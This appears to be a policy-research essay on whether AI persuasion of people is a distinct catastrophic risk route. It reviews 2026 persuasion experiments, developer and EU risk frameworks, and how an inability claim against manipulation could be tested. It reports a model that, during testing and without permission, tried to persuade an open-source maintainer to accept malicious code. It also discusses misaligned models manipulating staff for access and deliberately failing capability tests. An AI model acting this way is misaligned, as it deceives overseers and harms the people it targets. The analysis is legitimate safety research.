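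Generous assumptions about an expert team don't carry over to known weapons, because OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's equivalent for those weapons describe people with basic training. The assumptions also have to cover the specific resource that persuasion could add. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team includes money and scientists, but it doesn't mention an accomplice at a laboratory, at a supplier or at the AI company.

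## Can present AI move people to costly action?

A persuaded person adds to an attacker's resources only by doing something. A virologist who comes to share a terrorist's politics but keeps working as before has contributed nothing. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure changes in opinion, which require no sacrifice, so they can't show whether a model could get someone to hand over money, a password or a sample.

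Several experiments published in 2026 also measured behavior. In some, AI got people to take small, lawful actions, and in one case it did so better than professionals. No experiment has asked a skilled person to help with serious harm.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each person chatted with a model for about seven minutes, either about a real petition or, in the control group, about a neutral subject such as recycling. The petitions were for causes like nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

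The model raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It had less effect on actions that took more money or effort. In the first experiment, people gave only about 8 pence more to the organization behind the petition, out of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They could also raise money for it by clicking a screen up to 100 times, and the model added only 2.3 clicks.

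Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much each experimental condition changed people's opinions and how much it increased petition signing. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change people's views of the petition, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The researchers could compare only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so there may still be a moderate correlation.

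The model changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but it increased signing mostly among those who did, so it was largely getting people to act on views they already held.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between belief and behavior in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models that argued for the theory substantially increased people's belief in it, but had little effect on the mock social media posts people wrote.

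### Raising real money

The best evidence that AI can get people to give up money comes from the experiment with professional canvassers that Import AI described. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. In text conversations, the canvassers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The experiment had 2,888 participants, including a control group that chatted about something else.

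People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to the model gave 21.3 pence more, about three times the increase. But the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the model than with the canvassers, so much of the model's advantage came from larger gifts.

About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new bonus, and neither the model nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on what they gave. In the related experiments on opinions, the model's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

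How much this fading matters depends on the harm. An engineer who approves a bad code change has to be willing for only a few minutes, but someone who joins a weapons program has to stay willing for months or years. A recruiter would therefore have to keep persuading them, as Aum Shinrikyo's leaders did with their members.

The model also wrote faster and longer replies than elite debaters, an advantage it might lose if it posed as a human. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the model to human speed and length, it changed opinions no more than debaters who had trained against it. Even so, few attackers could hire a champion debater to write to every target.

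### Manipulation and money

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others talked to a model with the same hidden goal but no such instructions. A third group read cards that favored one side instead of talking to an AI.

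This table compares the first group with the people who read the cards. The figures for switching sides cover only people who began on the opposite side.

| Subject | Switched sides: cards | Switched sides: AI | Committed money: cards | Committed money: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Investment | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Supplements | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

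The AI changed more minds than the cards did on all three subjects, but it clearly affected spending only in the investment study. The small differences in spending in the other two could be due to chance. The investment study was the only one in which participants could hope to get their money back with a profit, so its result doesn't show that the AI could persuade people to make a sacrifice.

AI raised donations a lot for Save the Children but only a little here, probably in part because Claude asked for the donation itself, while Gemini argued about a policy and participants were asked for money later, in a separate step. The comparison groups also differed, and reading one-sided cards can be persuasive too. If the direct request explains the difference, a test that only measures changed opinions could miss much of a model's ability to get people to do something by asking them directly.

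Counting manipulative tactics wouldn't be a good substitute for measuring behavior, because a model that rarely uses them may still persuade people effectively. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained such a tactic when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't. But the model usually had about the same effect on people either way, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success.

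### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued about politics only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The researchers built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, it secretly argued with some of them about universal basic income, always against the view they already held.

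The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for a basic income of $1,500 a month. At the end, a single open conversation with people who had used the ordinary chatbot moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of the people in the hidden-argument group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would average only about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A few passing remarks seem to persuade people much less than a sustained argument does.

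This is reassuring about a model that tries to influence the public through everyday chats. Simon (2026) likewise argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be hard.

The experiment is less reassuring about the cases that matter most to an AI company. Users regularly ask a coding assistant about code and security settings, so it doesn't have to wait for those topics to come up. A human attacker with a persuasive model can write to the target directly. The experiment also measured only opinions, so it doesn't show how often a hidden persuader could get people to act.

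### Requests that come closer to harm

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people lied more for money after reading AI advice that encouraged dishonesty. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in a trial with 233 people that manipulative AI shifted their preferences toward options that were bad for them. These results suggest that AI can make people more willing to be dishonest in minor ways or accept bad bargains, but neither study involved hurting a stranger.

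Chatbots may also be able to change people's moral views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested a chatbot that discussed an immoral event with people and tried to change how wrong they thought it was. But a rating is an opinion, and the petition experiments give reason not to assume that behavior would change with it.

At least one model has also tried to persuade someone outside an experiment on persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that was trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge during the institute's testing. Without permission, it tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. This shows that a model may try to persuade people when it is stuck on a technical problem, but not that they will comply.

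Researchers can't ethically go further and try to talk a virologist into helping with a real attack. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so they used small stakes and invented products. Their participants, like those in the petition and donation experiments, were members of the public recruited online, not people with rare skills or access. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, adds that the DeepMind results don't necessarily predict real-world behavior, and that Google separately tests manipulation on dangerous topics such as terrorism.

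### Would the effects be smaller or larger in a real attack?

The main reason to expect smaller effects is how much the person stands to lose. Someone who helps with a biological attack risks prison, while someone who gives 21 pence to charity loses almost nothing and can feel good about it. Most people would also be horrified to be asked to help with an attack. Very few virologists sympathize with mass murder, and the petition experiments suggest that AI is better at getting sympathizers to act than at getting opponents to act.

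But an attacker would choose whom to approach rather than pick people at random. Suppose one person in 100 is receptive, each receptive person has a 1% chance of agreeing, and nobody else agrees. An experiment with 1,000 randomly chosen people would have a 90% chance of finding nobody who agreed. An attacker who could identify receptive people would have a 63% chance of finding an accomplice after approaching 100 of them.

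Romance scammers already select their targets this way. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, they quickly drop people who have little money, reply slowly or remain suspicious, and they spend their time on the rest.

Real attackers can also take longer than seven or ten minutes. In the same paper's week-long experiment, most participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of the messages they wrote to their two partners, and one described talking to it as "almost addictive". But time alone may not be enough. In the basic income experiment, weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of the hidden arguments was growing.

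The scammers' practice suggests that getting victims to hand over large sums is still the hard part. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed about AI said they used it in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. But the gangs leave this final stage to their most skilled human staff, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work. The interviews took place in 2024 and 2025, and models have improved since.

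An attacker can also avoid moral resistance by hiding the purpose of the work and paying for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents could commit physical crimes by hiring people online, with responsibility spread across everyone in the chain. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 paid tasks on a website where AI agents can hire people. About a third of the posts came from software, and the abuses ranged from credential fraud to automated reconnaissance. The posts don't show that anyone accepted the jobs. But the donation experiments are a poor guide to this kind of recruitment, because their participants gave money away, while a hired helper is paid.

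### How much of the quantitative version survives?

The quantitative version of the reduction argument relies on capable people being few and well guarded, and none of these experiments tested whether they are well guarded. The experiments do rule out the simple defense that AI can change what people say but not what they do.

These findings weaken the quantitative version most where a harm needs only easy actions that look innocent. In the London blackout simulation, a rise of about 17 percentage points in compliance could turn a small blackout into a total one, and the petition experiments found gains of 13 to 20 points. But the model would first have to talk with a large share of Londoners, and few of them would volunteer for a conversation. Deceiving an employee is easier in this respect because, as the phishing experiments suggest, an intruder may need only one person to open a link.

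The experiments hardly raise or lower the estimate for attacks that need a willing expert. In the DeepMind study, a difference of almost 3 percentage points in donations could have been due to chance, and an effect thousands of times smaller could matter among skilled people.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, but that we understand its persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. This uncertainty is a problem for the developer, who has to show that the risk is low. Nobody has shown that a model couldn't persuade a virologist, so a developer who uses the quantitative version for biological weapons has to rely on how few virologists there are and how closely others watch them.

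## How do developers and regulators classify the persuasion route?

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for before releasing a model. A company that accepted the reduction argument could leave persuasion out of its framework on the grounds that tests of biology and hacking already cover it. OpenAI and Anthropic leave persuasion out of their main frameworks, but neither gives that reason. Google has a threshold for manipulation, and the European Union treats manipulation as a separate risk.

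### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. It set four levels:

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Negligible, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Match a typical op-ed, or a conversation with a typical person | Cheap help for biased journalism, voter drives, scams and spear phishing |
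| High | Match a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A weapon for "controlling nation-states, extracting secrets, and interfering with democracy" |

OpenAI could release a model only if it rated Medium or below with safeguards in place. A model that wrote phishing emails as well as an ordinary scammer would have met this requirement.

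This framework fits badly with the reduction argument. OpenAI put its tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion, so a poor score at hacking couldn't clear a model that was good at deceiving people. OpenAI also let a high rating in any one category trigger restrictions, because abilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate. The correlational version of the argument, by contrast, assumes that persuasion won't get ahead of other abilities.

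One passage does resemble premise 6. OpenAI gave only a Medium rating to a model that helps existing weapons experts, partly because experts "already have significant domain expertise and reputation". But this is a reason to worry less about giving experts technical help, and it doesn't address a model that changes what those experts want to do.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

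- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for frontier AI to lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have produced the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
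- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not say which criterion they fail. It added that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Its examples were its work with C2PA, a group that develops standards for showing where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also mentions OpenAI's limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

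None of this is the reduction argument, because OpenAI doesn't claim that persuaded people would lack the means to do harm, or that its other tests would catch a model that recruits them. Its remedies suggest that it was thinking mainly about politics and the media. Labels on AI-generated videos, for example, may help voters but wouldn't help a laboratory technician who has spent a month talking to a chatbot.

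OpenAI did not move persuasion to its Research Categories, a group of five capabilities that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. One of the five, "Undermining Safeguards", includes deception, so it partly covers a model that misleads its own developers. But as with Long-range Autonomy, a technically weak model would trigger no response, however well it deceived them.

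### Which criterion might persuasion fail?

The answer depends on which harm you have in mind. Here is how two cases might fare:

| Criterion | A campaign to sway an election | An insider persuaded to sabotage a dangerous site |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly, through changes in opinion | Poorly |
| Severe | Unclear, since the harm depends on what the winner does | Yes, if the site is dangerous enough |
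| Net new | Probably, because of the lower cost | Possibly, for attackers who could not have recruited anyone themselves |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually not | Yes |

OpenAI has a fair case for excluding election campaigns, because they last for months and opponents can answer false claims while there is still time. The case for excluding the persuaded insider is much weaker. Persuading the insider may also take months, but OpenAI's criterion is about the harm, and an explosion at a chemical plant is just as sudden and permanent when somebody was talked into causing it.

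Using AI to recruit scientists through persuasion can meet OpenAI's "net new" criterion, even though Shoko Asahara recruited chemists decades before ChatGPT. The criterion covers outcomes that are new in cost, scale or attacker, and a lone extremist with no charisma could not have held thousands of patient, well-informed conversations with scientists in 2021.

The best remaining reason to exclude persuasion is that it is hard to measure. Nobody knows how well success at harmless persuasion, such as getting signatures or donations, predicts the ability to recruit someone for an attack. OpenAI may therefore be right that it can't yet set a sound threshold. But if only measurable risks count, a company will exclude the risks it understands least, and their exclusion is poor evidence that they are small.

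Zvi Mowshowitz opposed the decision. Shyam Krishna, who works on AI policy at RAND Europe, was more cautious. He told *Fortune* that OpenAI seemed to be changing its approach, treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or for its own usage policies, and that it remained to be seen how this would work in areas like politics. Zach Stein-Perlman and the anonymous researcher *Fortune* interviewed defended the decision. Their case is strongest for influence campaigns, which need many accounts and a lot of text and so leave evidence a company can find. An attacker who needs to persuade only one person leaves much less evidence.

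### Europe lists manipulation separately

Three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, the European Union published its *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI. The Code is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's obligations, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation.

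The Code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers. Because it includes high-stakes decision-makers, the definition covers part of the persuasion route that OpenAI's remedies don't cover. That category clearly includes a chief executive whom a model persuades to relax safety standards, but probably not a help desk worker who resets passwords, even if one of those passwords opens a power company's network.

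Because manipulation is listed separately, a company can't skip it on the grounds that its model failed the biology and cyber tests. It could still use the quantitative version of the reduction argument to claim that the risk is acceptable, but it would have to make that case for manipulation specifically. It would need evidence about the world as well as the model. According to a comparison of company frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), the Code tells companies to consider "model-independent data" when they identify risks, which is the kind of data Premise 6 needs.

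The Code will take longer to affect older models. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These older models include many of the technically weaker ones to which the reduction argument best applies.

### OpenAI brings manipulation back without a threshold

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). Manipulation reappears there as one of four categories of systemic risk. OpenAI describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

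For the other three categories, OpenAI estimates how likely and severe the harm would be and sets capability tiers. It does neither for manipulation, saying it is still in the "early stages" of developing an approach. It also thinks many of these risks are better handled by measures such as monitoring after release than by testing the model beforehand.

Monitoring is a reasonable way to deal with influence campaigns. Their effect depends on who runs them, how many accounts they use and whether anyone pays attention, and a test before release can't measure any of these. But monitoring supports a control argument, not an inability claim. It works only while the model runs on OpenAI's computers, and it has to pick out a recruiter's messages from millions of ordinary friendly ones. It may also come too late, because an employee can copy a file before anyone reviews the conversation that persuaded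 them.

OpenAI also splits the persuasion route between categories, and nobody is required to add up the persuasion risk across them. If a model blackmailed an engineer on its own initiative, the case would fall under loss of control, which includes conduct that would count as extortion if a human did it. If a user had the same model write the threats, the case might fall under manipulation, but OpenAI's examples of manipulation are all about public opinion.

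OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. But the law goes further than the framework on manipulation, which only the document written for regulators includes.

The Preparedness Framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after the model Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted the same day, cited the evidence about Astra and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company planned more secure research environments, more monitoring of models' reasoning and more alignment research.

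On September 1, OpenAI was still using the existing framework to rate Astra. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges its safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. The reasons OpenAI gave for the rewrite concern hacking, so the rewrite may well leave the classification of persuasion unchanged.

### Google's exploratory level

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind announced a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model at this level could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In the framework's current version, from April 2026, the company keeps the level but calls it exploratory.

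Under Google's definition, a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI.

The wording leaves several things open:

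- "Systematically" seems to exclude a model that usually fails, but a recruiter who fails with 99 experts and wins over the hundredth may have all the help he needs.
- "Beliefs and behavior" may exclude a model that changes only behavior. In the British petition experiments, AI increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause.
- "Identified high stakes contexts" depends on which contexts Google identifies, and the definition names none.

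A defender could apply the reduction argument to the last part of the definition, which concerns expected harm. If persuaded people rarely have the means to do serious damage, even a very persuasive model might not add harm at a severe scale. Google therefore leaves room for the argument, but requires it to be established for each model and doesn't treat a weak score in biology as sufficient.

For models at this level, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which protects the model's weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other groups outside government. Google considers this enough partly because it expects the harm to be slow, but it recommends the same protection for models that help with biological weapons or cyber attacks. It reserves stronger protection for models that greatly speed up AI research.

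Google's framework has two other gaps. First, in April 2026 Google added "Tracked Capability Levels" to catch less extreme risks earlier. It set them for weapons and misalignment but not for manipulation, so none applies to a moderately persuasive model. Second, the manipulation level covers only misuse. If a misaligned model persuaded Google's own staff to give it more access, the nearest category would be "Stealth and Situational Awareness", which concerns whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. A model might do badly on both and still be good at persuading people.

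### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for persuasion. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy mentions manipulation only as something a developer might need evidence about. For example, in its recommendations on misaligned AI, Anthropic suggests showing that models "lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate, or sabotage users". A model that is very good at manipulation could still meet this recommendation, because it concerns trustworthiness rather than ability.

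In a footnote to version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic recognized "the potential risks of highly persuasive AI models" but said it left persuasion out because it believed the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". This reason is close to OpenAI's criterion of measurability, and like OpenAI's reasons, it doesn't depend on what persuaded people could do.

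Manipulation does appear in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other rules. Anthropic's first description of the framework listed cyber offense, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. By July 2026, its description included "harmful manipulation". California's law is therefore unlikely to be the reason for the addition, and the European Code is a more likely one. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has tiers for manipulation, and it tried to apply them in its inconclusive test of Claude Mythos 5.1.

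Anthropic says it wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and to meet other legal obligations elsewhere. This is sensible, but it means readers can't infer anything about how well a model persuades from a statement that it is below every threshold in the policy.

### How much harm counts as severe?

Whether persuasion "adds little" also depends on how much harm a company has in mind:

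| Source | What counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident |
| Anthropic, current policy | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems |
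| EU AI Act | Large-scale effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, with no set figure |

If a model persuaded a pilot to crash a plane as the Germanwings co-pilot did, 150 people could die. That toll is well above the threshold in OpenAI's governance framework and far below the one in its Preparedness Framework. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin killed 20 people in two attacks, which is below both thresholds. With the same model and evidence, a developer could therefore defend the quantitative version of the reduction argument under the higher threshold but not under the lower one.

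The phrase "from a single incident" also excludes losses that reach $1 billion only when many incidents are added together. If AI-run scams took $20,000 each from 100,000 people, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near $1 billion. Persuasion is well suited to this kind of harm because a model can repeat a small success many times.

The definitions also differ on how closely the model has to be involved. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have occurred without it. A strict reading of "directly" would exclude the persuasion route, because a person always acts between the model and the harm, but it would also exclude a terrorist who follows a model's recipe, which Anthropic plainly meant to cover. OpenAI's governance framework requires only that a model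 "materially contribute" to the deaths. This wording suits persuasion better because it can cover a model that worsened an existing plot or conflict without starting it.

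## What would an inability claim have to show to cover the human route?

To claim inability on the human route, a developer could try to show that the model can't manipulate people. Alternatively, the developer could leave persuasion untested and show that an attack would fail even if the model had already persuaded every skilled helper it needed.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* describes how to argue that a misaligned model working inside an AI company can't manipulate people. It treats manipulation separately from cyber attack because a model that fails at hacking could still use an employee's access through manipulation. The defenses also differ, since researchers have designed most controls on such models to catch sabotage in code, and bad advice may contain no code to check.

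The paper divides manipulation into incentives (bribes and threats), persuasion and deception, and calls for evidence that the model fails at all three. A model with no money may be unable to bribe people but still be very good at deceiving them.

### Testing the model on people

A direct inability claim rests on tests in which the model tries to manipulate people and fails. In the test the paper proposes, a participant plays an employee who has to debug code or draw a conclusion from a pile of documents with an AI assistant's help. The assistant has a hidden goal that requires the participant to take a specific action, such as revealing a password or running a command that needs special permission. The action has to seem at least slightly suspicious, or agreeing to it would prove nothing, but not so outrageous that everyone would refuse. According to the paper, nobody had run such a test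 on a frontier model in a realistic setting as of 2025.

Developers have run simpler tests. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in Britain, 421 of whom talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds. The others read flashcards. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was well below its alert threshold for manipulation, partly because it did not do significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But both models did better than the flashcards on most measures, so the study isn't evidence that either is unable to manipulate people.

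A direct test also has to use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for things like radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any such request. This difference in willingness doesn't show which model would persuade best if all of them tried.

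### How many trials would be enough?

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* gives an example of a passing result: 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. The paper doesn't work out how many trials this takes, but the calculation is short. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 99% confidence, this chance has to be at most 1% when p is 0.1%:

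**0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603**

Here are the approximate numbers for other thresholds, assuming that the model never succeeds:

| Success rate to rule out | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

If one trial succeeds, the number of trials needed rises from 4,600 to about 6,600. Each task must also meet the threshold separately, so ten tasks would need 46,000 trials with no successes. Even if Google's chatbot had influenced none of the 421 people who talked to it, the result would have ruled out only success rates above about 1.1%.

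The trials have to be independent, which in practice means testing a new person each time. Suppose one person in 1,000 always gives in and nobody else ever does. If a developer ran ten sessions with each of 460 people, it would have 4,600 trials but a 63% chance of having tested no one who gives in.

Running 4,600 half-hour sessions with online volunteers at $15 an hour would cost about $35,000, which is manageable. Finding 4,600 people who resemble the real targets is much harder. If Montague is right that only 40 to 70 Americans have the resources to misuse viral genomes, that group is far too small for a test of this size.

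Testing the general public instead could miss the danger completely. If one participant in 10,000 is a virologist, a model that persuades half of all virologists and nobody else has a 79% chance of persuading no one in 4,603 trials.

Even the groups that researchers can easily reach differ a lot. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries in their study. They also found that success in one subject, such as finance, didn't reliably predict success in another.

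A rate of 0.1% is also high for a model that can try many times. A model that succeeds exactly 0.1% of the time and makes one attempt on each of 2,000 employees has an 86% chance of at least one success. If users of a public model made a million attempts, about 1,000 would succeed. The paper's example of an acceptable chance that a model gets its weights out is one in a million per year. If every successful manipulation led to a leak, even one attempt a year would carry 1,000 times that chance.

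### Showing that the model lacks a prerequisite

An indirect claim avoids most of these trials by showing that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* suggests three:

- **Situational awareness:** knowing what it is and where it is running, including which employees have which permissions and where its weights are.
- **Strategic planning:** the ability to make and adapt a long plan, discussed earlier.
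- **Theory of mind:** working out what other people believe, want and feel, and predicting how they will react.

According to the paper, indirect claims are weaker because they need the extra assumption that the list covers every way the model could manipulate someone. Strength in one ability can also make up for weakness in another. A model that understands people well but plans badly might still manipulate them in a short conversation.

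Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro contains such a claim. Outside testers found that the model was substantially inclined to deceive people strategically in limited circumstances. But Google considered severe harm very unlikely because the model solved only 3 of 11 challenges in situational awareness and 1 of 4 in stealth.

This may be a good reason not to fear a model acting alone, but it hardly applies when a human uses the model to persuade other people. The user already knows who works at the target company and can make the plan. Theory of mind is the only one of the three prerequisites that the model might still have to supply, and experimental evidence now suggests that a model can persuade people without much of it.

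*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAI's o3 on a persuasion game. The persuader has to get a target to choose a specific policy proposal out of three, and knows more about the proposals' effects than the target does. Revealing two particular facts will win the target over, but revealing everything will make the target prefer a different proposal. In the harder version, the persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants before deciding what to reveal.

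Moore and colleagues began with a simple bot that responded only to relevant facts, then replaced it with people. Some of these people played a role with preferences the researchers had assigned, and others followed their own preferences. These are the success rates in the harder version:

| Target | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% |
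| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance, but it persuaded people at least as well as the human persuaders did. A developer who took the bot result as evidence of weak theory of mind might have wrongly concluded that o3 couldn't persuade people. With people who had assigned preferences, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted, and mostly gave them a lot of information.

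The samples were small, with 43 games for o3 in the second row and 23 in the third, so its lead over human persuaders in those rows could be due to chance. People were also easier to persuade than the bot for innocent reasons. They volunteered what they wanted to know and could go along with the persuader when two options seemed equally good. In the games with assigned preferences, they almost never chose worse than the bot would have. So the experiment doesn't show that o3 can talk people into harming themselves or others, though it does show that failing a test of theory of mind is poor evidence that a model can't persuade.

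### What a realistic test may do to people

A direct test is most convincing when the participant believes that the action matters, but that is also when the test is hardest to justify. People who know they are in a manipulation study are harder to manipulate, so *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* proposes not telling them about the assistant's hidden goal. An ethics board would still have to approve the deception. King wrote in March 2026 that Google was still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

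Harmless persuasion tests can support an inability claim only if the model fails them. A model that can't get an engineer to break a minor rule probably can't get the same engineer to leak the company's most valuable files, although someone who wouldn't break a rule for convenience might do so for a moral cause. But current models often succeed at getting signatures, donations and clicks, so these tests don't give the developer the failure that the claim needs.

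### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Simulating people would solve both the ethical problem and the shortage of participants. A developer could run millions of conversations between the model and other models that play employees or scientists without harming anyone.

Models don't respond to persuasion as people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments with an online forum where people state whether a reply changed their view. Models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. In a simulation that uses models in place of people, a model that manipulates mainly through emotions could therefore seem less persuasive than it is.

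Results also depend on how the target is simulated. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that an ordinary language model playing the target responded too strongly to a naive persuader, while a target with a more structured model of belief changed its beliefs less. Changing the target also changed which frontier models ranked as the best persuaders. Checking that several simulations agree may not solve this, since *Wrong Together* (2026) points out that they may agree because they share the same error.

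A model's failure to persuade simulated people is stronger support for an inability claim if they are easier to persuade than real people. If they are harder to persuade, the failure is falsely reassuring, as it would have been with Moore and colleagues' bot. A developer therefore needs evidence from real people that its simulated ones are at least as easy to persuade as real people on the task in question.

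Simulations are still useful for screening. *SusBench* (2025), which studied how AI agents respond to deceptive website designs, suggests testing with such agents first, then running cautious experiments on humans. A model that easily manipulates simulated employees deserves a closer look, and the developer can reserve tests with human participants for the most worrying tactics.

### Models that hide what they can do

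A misaligned model might fail any capability test on purpose. This is a bigger problem for tests of manipulation, because misleading evaluators about its abilities is itself a form of manipulation, so a model that is better at manipulation may also be better at faking the result.

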